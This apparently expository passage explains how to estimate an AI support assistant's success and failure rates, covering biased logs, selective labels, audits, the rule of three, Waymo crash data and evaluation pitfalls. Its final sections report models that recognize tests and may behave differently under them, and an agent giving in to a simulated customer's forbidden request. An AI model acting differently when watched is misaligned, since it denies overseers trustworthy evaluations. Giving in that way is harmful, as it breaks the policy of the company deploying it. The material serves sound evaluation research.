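Ecologists have the same problem with wildlife records, because people record where they saw a plant or animal but seldom where they looked and found none. *Presence-Only Data and the EM Algorithm* (Ward, Hastie and colleagues, 2009) combines such sightings with a separate sample of places where nobody knows whether the species is present. This second sample serves the same purpose as the company's record of all requests. The algorithm alternates between estimating whether the species is present at those places and refitting the model.

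A few years later, researchers still disagreed about whether presence-only data can also show how common a species is. Royle and colleagues claimed in a 2012 paper that it could. Hastie and Fithian (2013) respond in *Inference from presence-only data; the ongoing controversy* that nobody can learn the overall rate without "unjustified simplifying assumptions".

An assumption about the shape of a curve can determine the estimated level of success without looking like a claim about that level. Suppose an assistant succeeds on 40% of short requests, 25% of medium ones and 10% of long ones. A positive-only log and a record of all requests give only the proportions between these rates, 1 to 0.625 to 0.25. An analyst then assumes that success follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which the odds of success change by the same factor at each step. The only rates that fit both the curve and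 the proportions are 80%, 50% and 20%, with odds of 4, 1 and ¼. The analyst gets a single, exact answer, but each rate is twice the true one. The data can't reveal the mistake because both sets of rates would produce the same log.

In *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence*, Wang, Samarasekara and Stone found that an established method for recovering the absolute level often failed even when the data met its stated conditions. They proposed a less demanding condition but agreed that some added assumption is necessary.

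Customers may click "solved" more readily for some types of request, and ecologists have a similar problem because people record more sightings in places they can easily reach. Warton, Renner and Ramp (2013), in *Model-Based Control of Observer Bias for the Analysis of Presence-Only Data*, include variables such as accessibility in the model, then predict where the species lives as if every place were equally accessible. If a company's "solved" button is easy to see in its app but easy to miss in its emails, the company could include the channel in its model and predict the click rate for each type as if every request came through the same channel. But if all technical faults arrived by email, the company couldn't tell whether a low click rate meant that the AI handled them poorly or that customers missed the button.

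### When someone's decision hides the outcome

If a bank rejects a loan application, it doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It is less severe than the problem of a log that records only successes, because the bank sees both repayments and defaults among the loans it grants.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) proposes a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose the support company's staff review the assistant's drafts, and the company learns the outcome only for drafts they send. The most lenient reviewer sends 95 of every 100. To test how well the assistant's confidence score would choose 80 drafts to send, the company takes those 95, removes the 15 with the lowest confidence and counts the failures among the rest. It can then compare this count with the number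 of failures among the drafts sent by a stricter reviewer who sends 80 of every 100.

Contraction works even if reviewers notice things the logs don't record, as long as the company assigns drafts to reviewers at random. It can't show what would happen if the company sent every draft, because no reviewer sent every draft they were given.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for biased samples often can't deal with selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions. For example, if every reviewer blocks every draft in Welsh, there are no Welsh outcomes to reweight.

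*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) handles selective labels and a change in the mix of inputs together. Its method uses the labeled cases to predict the loss for each kind of case and averages these predictions over the new population. It then corrects the average using the prediction errors on labeled cases, much like the debiased estimate of the worst share described earlier. A labeled case counts more in this correction if its kind is becoming more common or rarely gets a label. When the support company launches in the new country, requests in unsupported languages grow from 3% to 23% of the total. If only one in ten of the earlier requests in these languages had a label, each labeled request would count 10 × 23/3, or about 77, times.

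They tested the method on records from American intensive care units. They trained a model on data from one hospital and estimated its error at three others with a different mix of ages and ethnic groups. In the first experiment, the patients were real but the outcomes were simulated, so the true error was known. Older patients had a higher risk and were less likely to have a label. The new estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals, but it did not clearly have the lowest total error. At one hospital, a method that corrected only for the difference in patients did about as well, and at another, a method that corrected only for the missing labels did. At the third, the results were too uncertain to rank the methods.

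The second experiment used real test results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. In some cases, such as a heart-failure marker at two of the hospitals, ignoring the change in patients gave much lower estimates of error. Nobody knows what the tests would have shown for the other patients, so this experiment shows that the choice of method affects the estimate but not which estimate is right.

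The method assumes that, among cases with the same recorded features, the chance of having a label doesn't depend on the outcome. When Ulichney and Coston broke this assumption in simulations by letting an unrecorded factor affect both labeling and the outcome, every estimator they tried became increasingly biased. A positive-only log breaks the assumption completely because only successes are labeled. The estimated failure rate is therefore zero for every type, whatever weights are used.

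### Judging success from the conversation

The company may still have the text of conversations that nobody marked. A customer who asks the same question three times probably did not get a useful answer.

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe how to search for such signs with "scanners", which may be simple text searches or language models that act as judges. For chatbots, they suggest ready-made tools that classify topics or sentiment. For agents, they suggest looking for tool errors and runs that hit a limit. In their example from a cybersecurity test, searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals, but reading the logs turned up clear refusals that used other words. They consider language models promising for finding explicit signals, but note that results vary by context and advise having people check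 the output.

A judge can't recover a fact that the conversation doesn't contain. For example, whether a refund was due may depend on a delivery record. Automatic verdicts can also differ from human ones even when there is plenty of evidence. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite a finding that the software's maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a test of fixing software bugs. They also found the opposite error on a simulated airline service desk, where errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led evaluators to understate agents' success on five attempts in a row by nearly 50%. Unlike these benchmarks, support conversations have no expected results written in advance, and in the customer-service tests by Laskar and colleagues, the pass rate depended heavily on which model was the judge.

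High overall agreement with people is not much comfort if competence is concentrated. Suppose a judge recognizes 95% of the assistant's successes but also passes 30% of its failures. It agrees with human checkers on 92% of requests, and it puts the overall success rate at 87.6%, only a point below the truth. The results by type are much worse:

| Request type | True success rate | Rate according to the judge |
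|---|---|---|
| Billing | 98% | 93.7% |
| Passwords | 95% | 91.8% |
| Refunds | 80% | 82.0% |
| Technical faults | 40% | 56.0% |
| Unsupported language | 10% | 36.5% |

Most of the judge's mistakes on weak types are failures it lets through, so the assistant looks more even than it is. If the company knows both of the judge's error rates, it can correct for them:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{judged rate} - 0.30}{0.95 - 0.30}$$

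For unsupported languages this gives 0.065/0.65, or 10%. But the judge may well be worse at Welsh than at English, so the company needs the judge's error rates for each type, which it can get only by having people check some of the conversations.

### Checking a random sample

If people have to check conversations anyway, they can check a random sample of all requests, marked and unmarked. A random audit doesn't depend on who clicked "solved" or on the system handling any type of request perfectly. If software can sort requests by type beforehand, the company can sample the same number from each type so that rare types get enough checks. Dubois and colleagues also recommend oversampling rare but important categories.

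The table gives 95% confidence intervals (calculated by Wilson's method, which works well for rates near 0 or 100%) for an audit that happens to find the true rates:

| Request type | Share acceptable | Interval, 100 checks | Interval, 400 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 98% | 93.0–99.4% | 96.1–99.0% |
| Passwords | 95% | 88.8–97.8% | 92.4–96.7% |
| Refunds | 80% | 71.1–86.7% | 75.8–83.6% |
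| Technical faults | 40% | 30.9–49.8% | 35.3–44.9% |
| Unsupported language | 10% | 5.5–17.4% | 7.4–13.3% |

With 100 checks per type, or 500 in all, the company would also know its overall success rate to within about 2 points and the equal-weight average to within about 3. A random sample of 500 requests, drawn without regard to type, would give the overall rate to within about 3 points but would include only about 15 requests in unsupported languages. Even 20 checks per type are useful for a first look. If 2 out of 20 requests in unsupported languages succeed, the interval runs from 2.8% to 30.1%. That is far too wide to track improvements, but it is enough to show that most of these requests fail.

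A company that can't run 500 checks can combine a smaller audit with its log. Ecologists do something similar. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (Fithian, Elith and colleagues, 2014) combines plentiful but biased sightings with smaller planned surveys, for many species at once, so that the surveys help correct the sightings' bias. Here, 100 checks on billing alone would replace the guess that billing never fails. If 98 of them found successes, the ratios would give an overall success rate of 88.6%, with an interval from 84.1% to 89.9%, provided customers mark successes equally often on every type.

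Another 100 checks on technical faults would test that condition. If customers marked those successes twice as readily as billing successes, the log and the billing audit together would predict a success rate of 80%. An audit that found 40% would reveal the bias and its size. The company should audit the types where it most suspects that customers behave differently, since agreement on two types doesn't prove that the other three are free of bias.

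The staff who check the conversations have to look up whether the refund was due or the fault went away, because a fluent answer can mislead them as easily as it can a customer. They also have to include conversations that customers abandoned. The audit still covers only requests that arrive, so it can't measure demand from people who gave up after earlier failures. To estimate that demand, the company could compare its current requests with those from the assistant's first weeks, or ask former customers why they stopped writing.

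## What does a long record without failures prove?

Suppose the support company replaces its assistant with a better one, and staff check the first 300 answers and find nothing wrong. Because they checked every one, the absence of failures is real evidence, which it would not be if the answers came from a log that omits failures. It shows that the assistant probably fails rarely, but not that it never fails.

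### The rule of three

If the assistant fails on a share $p$ of requests, and each request is an independent draw from the same traffic, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If a system handles 300 requests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. With 3,000 requests, the limit drops to about 0.1%. A single failure raises the numerator from 3 to 4.7, so one wrong answer in 300 would give a limit of about 1.6%.

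The 95% describes the test, not this particular assistant. An assistant that fails at least 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of handling 300 requests without a failure. But if the company tried twenty assistants, each with a 1% failure rate, there would be a 63% chance that at least one had a clean record. That record would prove very little if the company then kept that assistant and disregarded the others.

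The requests also have to be independent. If 30 customers each asked almost the same question ten times, the 300 successes would provide little more evidence than 30, and the limit would be close to 10%. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, accept that successive decisions by a car's software are at best approximately independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model in which the chance of failure can depend on whether the previous run failed. The rule also assumes the system stays the same, so an update to the assistant restarts the count unless the company has reason to think the new version is no worse.

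### 275 million miles

The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), where Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers. Those drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

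Even that figure assumes no deaths. With one death, the cars would have to drive about 435 million miles. Estimating a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

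Operators have since collected far more evidence, mostly by carrying passengers. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but the record includes deaths. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the evaluator counts every crash or only those the system caused. At the human rate, 271 million miles would produce only about three deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately.

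Waymo instead compares more frequent events with estimates for human drivers on similar streets. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. In three cities it had none at all, which makes it possible to apply the rule of three:

| City | Driverless miles | Upper limit per million miles (3/n) | Human drivers, per million miles |
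|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Waymo's figures show a 100% reduction in all three cities, but the evidence is much weaker in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance there, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have a 15% chance of having none. A count of zero can also be provisional, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time.

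Waymo chose the comparison and collected the data on its own cars, so independent checks matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, counted the crashes that people would normally report to the police. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate 68% below that of human drivers. The difference varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small (Carrier Management, 2026). The study covers about 50 million miles, so it can't confirm Waymo's newer figures, but it shows how much an overall rate can depend on where the cars drive.

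### What can be missing from a clean record

The support company's 300 requests also came mostly from the busiest types. If they arrived in the usual proportions, the exact version of the calculation gives these limits:

| Request type | Requests checked | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | 150 | 2.0% |
| Passwords | 90 | 3.3% |
| Refunds | 30 | 9.5% |
| Technical faults | 21 | 13.3% |
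| Unsupported language | 9 | 28.3% |

The upper limit on the overall failure rate is 1%, but the assistant could be failing on more than a quarter of requests in unsupported languages. Staff would have to check about 10,000 requests from ordinary traffic to lower the limit for unsupported languages to 1%.

Rarer types of request may not appear at all. A type that makes up 0.1% of traffic is absent from 1,000 requests with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. The assistant could fail on every request of that type and still have a perfect record. This is consistent with the rule of three, which allows an overall failure rate of up to 0.3% after 1,000 clean requests.

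The company can estimate how much of its traffic it hasn't sampled yet by counting the types it has seen exactly once. Suppose it sorts 20 requests into narrow types and finds six about invoice dates, five password resets, four late refunds, two broken routers, and one each about a damaged parcel, a change of address and a gift card. Three of the 20 requests belong to types seen only once, so the chance that the next request will be of a new type is about 3/20, or 15%. In general,

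$$P(\text{next type is new}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

where $N_1$ is the number of types seen once. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. To see why it works, take one request out of the sample and ask whether its type appears among the others. For the damaged parcel, the change of address and the gift card, it doesn't. So 3 of the 20 requests would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 19.

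If 12 types appear exactly once in 1,000 clean requests, about 1.2% of traffic would belong to types the company has never seen. The rule of three limits failures to about 0.3% of all traffic, so the assistant could be failing on at most about a quarter of that unseen traffic. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show which types are missing, and it applies only while they stay rare. The estimate of unseen traffic also depends on how finely the company sorts requests. If it used only the five broad types, none would appear just once in 1,000 requests, and the estimate would be zero.

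### When the traffic changes

A clean record still gives some protection if the mix of requests changes, provided that no input becomes too much more common. Let $r(x)$ be the failure rate on input $x$. If the new traffic $P'$ never contains any input more than $k$ times as often as the old traffic $P$ did, then

$$\sum_x P'(x)\, r(x) \;\le\; k \sum_x P(x)\, r(x)$$

so the failure rate can rise at most $k$-fold. If unsupported languages grow from 3% to 20% of requests, and nothing else grows by a larger factor, $k$ is 20/3, or about 6.7. The 1% limit from 300 clean requests becomes 6.7%.

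The failure rate reaches this limit only if all the failures are in the type that grew. A 1% overall rate would then mean that the assistant fails on a third of requests in unsupported languages, and a third of 20% is 6.7%. If all the failures were in billing, the same shift would not raise the failure rate. The calculation is similar to the one for the worst share of traffic, but the company doesn't need to know the failure rate for any type.

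To keep the limit at 1% after this shift, the company would need 2,000 clean requests from the old traffic, but only 300 from the new traffic once the new customers have arrived. The $k$-fold limit is therefore mainly useful before a launch. It also has to hold for every input, not just for each broad type. If most of the new requests are in Welsh, and Welsh was previously only 0.1% of traffic, $k$ could be well over 100 and the limit would be useless.

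If an input never occurred before, $k$ is infinite. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets but not freeways, so it can't put an upper bound on the freeway crash rate, however many miles it includes. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities, saying it needed to improve how its cars handled freeway construction sites. McGregor and Hostetler recommend that developers start with a narrow scope in which they can test the system, and widen it as they gather data from actual use. The $k$-fold limit also fails when the right answers change, as they did when the refund window was shortened.

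### Predicting failures nobody has seen

A language model's answer can vary each time it runs, so a request it handled correctly may still have a small chance of failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small chances to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model will produce an unwanted output, by running the query many times or by reading the probabilities the model gives to particular words. They then measure how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows.

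They convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard forms for extreme values. If $\psi(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, this means that for large $n$

$$\ln \frac{1}{n} \approx a\,\psi(n) + b$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger values of $n$.

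In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose one support request in 100 has at least a 1 in $10^6$ chance of failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in $10^4$ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third, it will be 2.67 for one request in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The company should then expect the worst of 100,000 requests to fail about one time in 60, even though it saw no failures in the 1,000 requests it tested.

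Small chances of failure can also add up over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%, though no single request would look dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

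The average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. Since nearly three-quarters of the predictions were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Many of these errors were in predictions of tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. But such predictions are a poor basis for telling a regulator that a failure will happen less than once in a million requests.

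Those tests used the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues ran each of 10,000 queries at least 100 times and looked for a revealing keyword anywhere in the answer. Their predictions had an average error of 0.17 on the logarithmic scale. They also correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

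The method assumes that the ten worst queries in the test resemble the worse ones still to come. That is plausible when every query is an attempt to get the same information out of a model, but less plausible for a narrow system. If an assistant always fails on requests in Welsh, and one request in 10,000 is in Welsh, a test of 1,000 requests will probably include none of them. The ten highest scores may come from difficult refunds, and a line through them contains no information about Welsh. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme cases, and they assume that the test and the later queries come from the same distribution. They never predicted more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, while a popular model receives billions of queries.

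### Adding what engineers already believe

Bayesian methods combine test results with the other evidence safety engineers often have about a system, such as a review of its design. An assessor starts with a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it after each test. The difficulty is choosing the prior, because a test without failures may do little to correct a bad choice.

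Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for less. The assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than some goal $g$, and a lowest rate that is physically possible. The method then finds the worst prior that fits these statements. To support a claim that the failure rate is at most $p$, where $p$ is above the goal, the worst prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly on the goal and the rest just above $p$. After $n$ clean trials, confidence in the claim is at least

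$$\frac{\theta(1-g)^n}{\theta(1-g)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Suppose the support company's goal is a failure rate of 0.1%, and it wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%:

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Clean requests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

The rule of three requires about 300 requests without a failure, whatever anyone believes. Here the requirement ranges from 569 requests to zero, depending on a number the company chose before it checked any. No amount of testing could support a claim that the failure rate is below the 0.1% goal, because the company has stated no belief about rates below it.

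Zhao and colleagues set a goal for self-driving cars of a death rate one-hundredth that of human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to claim that they are at least as safe as human drivers, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure is 275 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) presents this approach as a way to make the required testing feasible for a developer with high prior confidence.

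They also consider cars that move to a new city after 69 million clean miles in the first. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the cars need no further driving. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, they need another 19 million clean miles in the new city, and at 80% they need about 170 million. The last figure is more than the first city required because the assessor had strong evidence about the cars' safety there, but has only a comparison between the cities as evidence for the new one.

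Cautious assumptions don't guarantee a cautious answer. Zhao and colleagues show that the most pessimistic prior for one claim can give overly optimistic results for another. Salako and Muhammad find a similar problem when failures have occurred. If the records show that a car's safety monitor made a mistake, but not whether it gave a false alarm or missed a danger, even a conservative analysis can make the monitor look safer than it is.

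The main objection is that the result depends heavily on the prior. The method reduces the required driving from 275 million miles to 69 million by starting from 90% confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than people. Establishing that confidence from driving alone would take about 21 billion miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues answer that it should come from other evidence, such as a simple backup system that engineers can verify and the past record of systems verified in the same way. This is reasonable for a backup that only has to bring a car to a safe stop. The support company might be able to verify a fixed rule that blocks refunds above a certain amount, but it has no simple way to verify in advance that the assistant will give the right advice about a broken router.

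## What can no measure of concentration settle?

More checking would shrink the uncertainty in almost every figure so far. But even if the support company knew its assistant's exact success rate on every request it has received, it would still have to decide which other requests matter. It also couldn't be sure that the assistant would do as well on unfamiliar requests, or with customers trying to make it fail.

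### Why "all possible tasks" doesn't work as a reference

If an evaluator seeks a neutral reference distribution by giving every possible task equal weight, all learning algorithms do equally well on average, counting only inputs they haven't already seen. Wolpert proved this in his no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s and explains it in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

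Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give a small example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how it turned out on earlier days. There are eight possible sequences of good and bad breakfasts. Any prediction method is right on all three days in one sequence, on two days in three sequences, on one day in another three, and never in the remaining one. This holds both for a method that expects past outcomes to repeat and for one that always expects a change.

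Suppose a company receives ten new kinds of refund request, and each kind might deserve approval or refusal, so there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible policies. Any assistant that always gives the same answer to the same kind of request gets all ten right under one policy, nine under ten policies and eight under 45. Averaged over all the policies, it gets five right, even if it approves everything.

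The spread of results is also the same for every such assistant. If the evaluator treated each policy as a separate type of task, coverage at a threshold of 80% would always be 56/1,024, or 5.5%. KL divergence and the Gini coefficient wouldn't vary either, so with this reference no assistant could be narrower than another.

Wolpert weights all problems equally as a tool, partly to show how much ordinary practice takes for granted, but he doesn't recommend those weights. With equal weights over all possible problems, a scientist who always picked the method with the worst results on held-out data would do as well as one who always picked the method with the best. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that equal weights amount to assuming that learning is impossible, because the next answer is a coin toss however many examples came before. They think anyone who uses those weights should have to justify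 them.

A weaker result holds despite their criticism. Any algorithm that learns from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. So every system is narrow by some reference. Wolpert adds that pointing out that the real world isn't uniform doesn't tell anyone which reference to use instead.

### Human tasks, simple tasks or a forecast

The most common choice is the range of tasks that people do. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object that people are specialists too. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, but he plays badly compared with chess programs. In their view, people seem general to themselves only because they can't see their own blind spots.

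Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the claim that human intelligence isn't general confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people's limited memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. An evaluator doesn't have to settle this dispute to choose reference tasks. Human tasks are a reasonable reference for a support assistant, whose customers are human, but a poor one for a system that predicts protein structures, because they leave out things people can't do.

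Goldfeder and colleagues would rather measure how quickly a system learns new tasks, including tasks beyond human ability that have "utility", a word they deliberately leave undefined. An evaluator who followed their advice would still have to choose which tasks were useful enough to include.

Another option is to give simple tasks more weight. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, argue that weighting all possible data sets equally favors data with no pattern to learn. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the data. Of all strings of a given length, at most about one in 1,000 has a program at least 11 bits shorter than the string itself. Real data are usually far more compressible. The researchers also found that neural networks designed for images could learn from tables of data on subjects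 such as airline delays, which suggests that very different problems share some of the same structure.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 measure of machine intelligence uses this kind of weighting. If $V_\nu$ is the reward a system can expect in environment $\nu$, its score is

$$\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_\nu$$

so each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that for any fixed behavior a computer could carry out, some language gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their construction gives heavy weight to an environment that stops all rewards as soon as a system departs from that behavior.

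Such a language would look rigged, and a more natural one might do better. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) turned the measure into a practical test using one simple language. Minor changes to that language made little difference to the results, though the paper acknowledges that this is only one data point. But even with a natural language, the score depends almost entirely on simple environments. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex. A system could therefore fail in nearly every environment and still get nearly full marks.

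The support company could instead use its own forecast of the requests it will receive. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend learning algorithms in a similar way. They point out that many algorithms take both data and a model, meaning a set of assumptions about the problem, and they think it is reasonable to ask only that such an algorithm do as well as possible given that model. A measure of breadth could likewise take a forecast as an input, and we would then expect its result to be right only if the forecast is.

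This is probably the best of the three references for a decision about one deployment, because it gives weight to the requests the decision will affect. But two companies with different forecasts can't compare their results. A company that bases its forecast on current traffic will also make its assistant look broad, since weighting by traffic raised the assistant's average from 64.6% to 88.6%.

### Inputs nobody has measured

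A forecast may include requests that the company has never received, such as photographs of damaged goods. Measures based on KL divergence, such as stability, can't cover these requests. Namkoong and colleagues think this rarely matters in practice, because they mostly study costs that vary continuously and can often assume that the current distribution already has a long tail. This is plausible for waiting times, where a very long wait is an extreme version of an ordinary one, but a photograph isn't an extreme version of a written request.

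*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) proposes a measure based on optimal transport that can include new inputs. It sets one penalty for changing how common an input is and another for changing the input itself. If the second penalty is infinite, the measure reduces to the kind that Namkoong and colleagues use. If it is finite, the evaluator has to decide how large a change it is to go from a written complaint to a photograph. A lower penalty makes the assistant look more fragile, and the evaluator can't determine the right penalty from the company's current logs.

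Allowing for every conceivable shift doesn't help either. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) observes that if any shift is possible, a very small one is usually enough to reverse the sign of a statistical result. An evaluator has to rule out some shifts to get a useful answer, and that answer isn't guaranteed to hold under the shifts ruled out.

Estimates for unfamiliar inputs also depend on how quickly performance can change. Suppose the longest requests the company has received are 200 words, and the assistant succeeds on 90% of them. If success falls by at most 5 points for every extra 100 words, it will be at least 75% at 500 words. If it could fall by up to 20 points, the guaranteed minimum is only 30%. If the assistant can't read past the 400th word, even that minimum may be too high. Results on shorter requests can suggest which assumption is reasonable, but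 they can't confirm that it holds beyond 200 words. Wolpert includes a preference for smooth patterns among the assumptions scientists often debate.

### Inputs that someone goes looking for

Ordinary customers don't choose their requests to make the assistant fail, but someone who wants an undeserved refund might. Suppose the assistant wrongly pays out on one request in a million. At 1,000 requests a month, the company would expect to see one about every 83 years, and correcting the fault would raise the overall success rate by only 0.0001 percentage points.

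If one request in a million makes an AI system fail, someone who used software to send a million different requests would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that did, even by searching at random. That person could then send it again and share it with others. If it grew to one request in 100, its share of traffic would have risen 10,000-fold. The failure rate on the worst tenth of earlier traffic would not have revealed this risk, because one request in a million hardly affects that rate.

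The company could pay people to look for such failures before anyone else does. If they found none, that would be some evidence that people with similar skills, tools and time would find none either, but much weaker evidence about someone with a better search method. Resistance to deliberate misuse therefore depends on who attempts it, and no fixed set of weights on inputs can capture that.

Systems with similar success rates can differ in how well they resist even unsophisticated pressure. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 tasks from τ-Bench Airline, an earlier version of the simulated airline service desk, in which the simulated customer pushes for something that the airline's policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally likely to succeed five times in a row on the benchmark's sound tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in to the customer.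 Both models are now old, but newer models with similar success rates could differ in the same way. Real customers might also push more often than simulated ones, especially after learning that it works.

### The software around the model

Evaluators usually report benchmark results under a model's name, but they test the model inside a harness, the software that gives it tasks and tools and manages the information it can use. The harness can greatly affect the results. In their review of agent tests, Kirgis and colleagues report that adding missing tools frequently improves performance by more than 10%.

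The harness also affects how uneven a model looks. Suppose the support assistant solves 40% of technical faults when it can only exchange messages with customers, but 75% when it can also test their connections. If its score on billing stays at 98%, the gap shrinks from 58 points to 23, although the model is the same. To compare models from different suppliers fairly, the company would have to test them all with the same harness. That harness may not get the best results from each model.

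Morris and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their jaggedness index, which compares models with people who have no tools, although both normally use tools such as calculators and search engines. They suggest measuring complete systems as well. The support company should do this, since its customers never use the model on its own.

A low score can also come from mistakes in the test. Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading. When the researchers removed these tasks, the average rate of success on five attempts in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents. The original scores had therefore understated the agents' ability.

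The two averages imply that agents succeeded five times in a row on only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks. An evaluator who had grouped those tasks together would have reported a fault in the test as a severe weakness in the agents. The researchers began by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed, so removing some of them was likely to raise the scores. The correction is credible mainly because they also checked each task by hand.

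Even a good measurement goes out of date. The company may rewrite the assistant's instructions, or its supplier may replace the model, and either change could affect how well the assistant handles types of request that nobody has retested. If customers learn that the assistant is good at billing, they may also start asking it harder billing questions, which would lower its success rate on billing even if billing's share of traffic stayed the same.

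### Systems that recognize a test

A model might also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a simple statistical probe could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal states of six models. At the best layer of each model, the probe scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The paper also describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model for misaligned behavior because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) also reports that frontier models can often recognize evaluations, and it offers a way to measure how easily models can detect a particular test.

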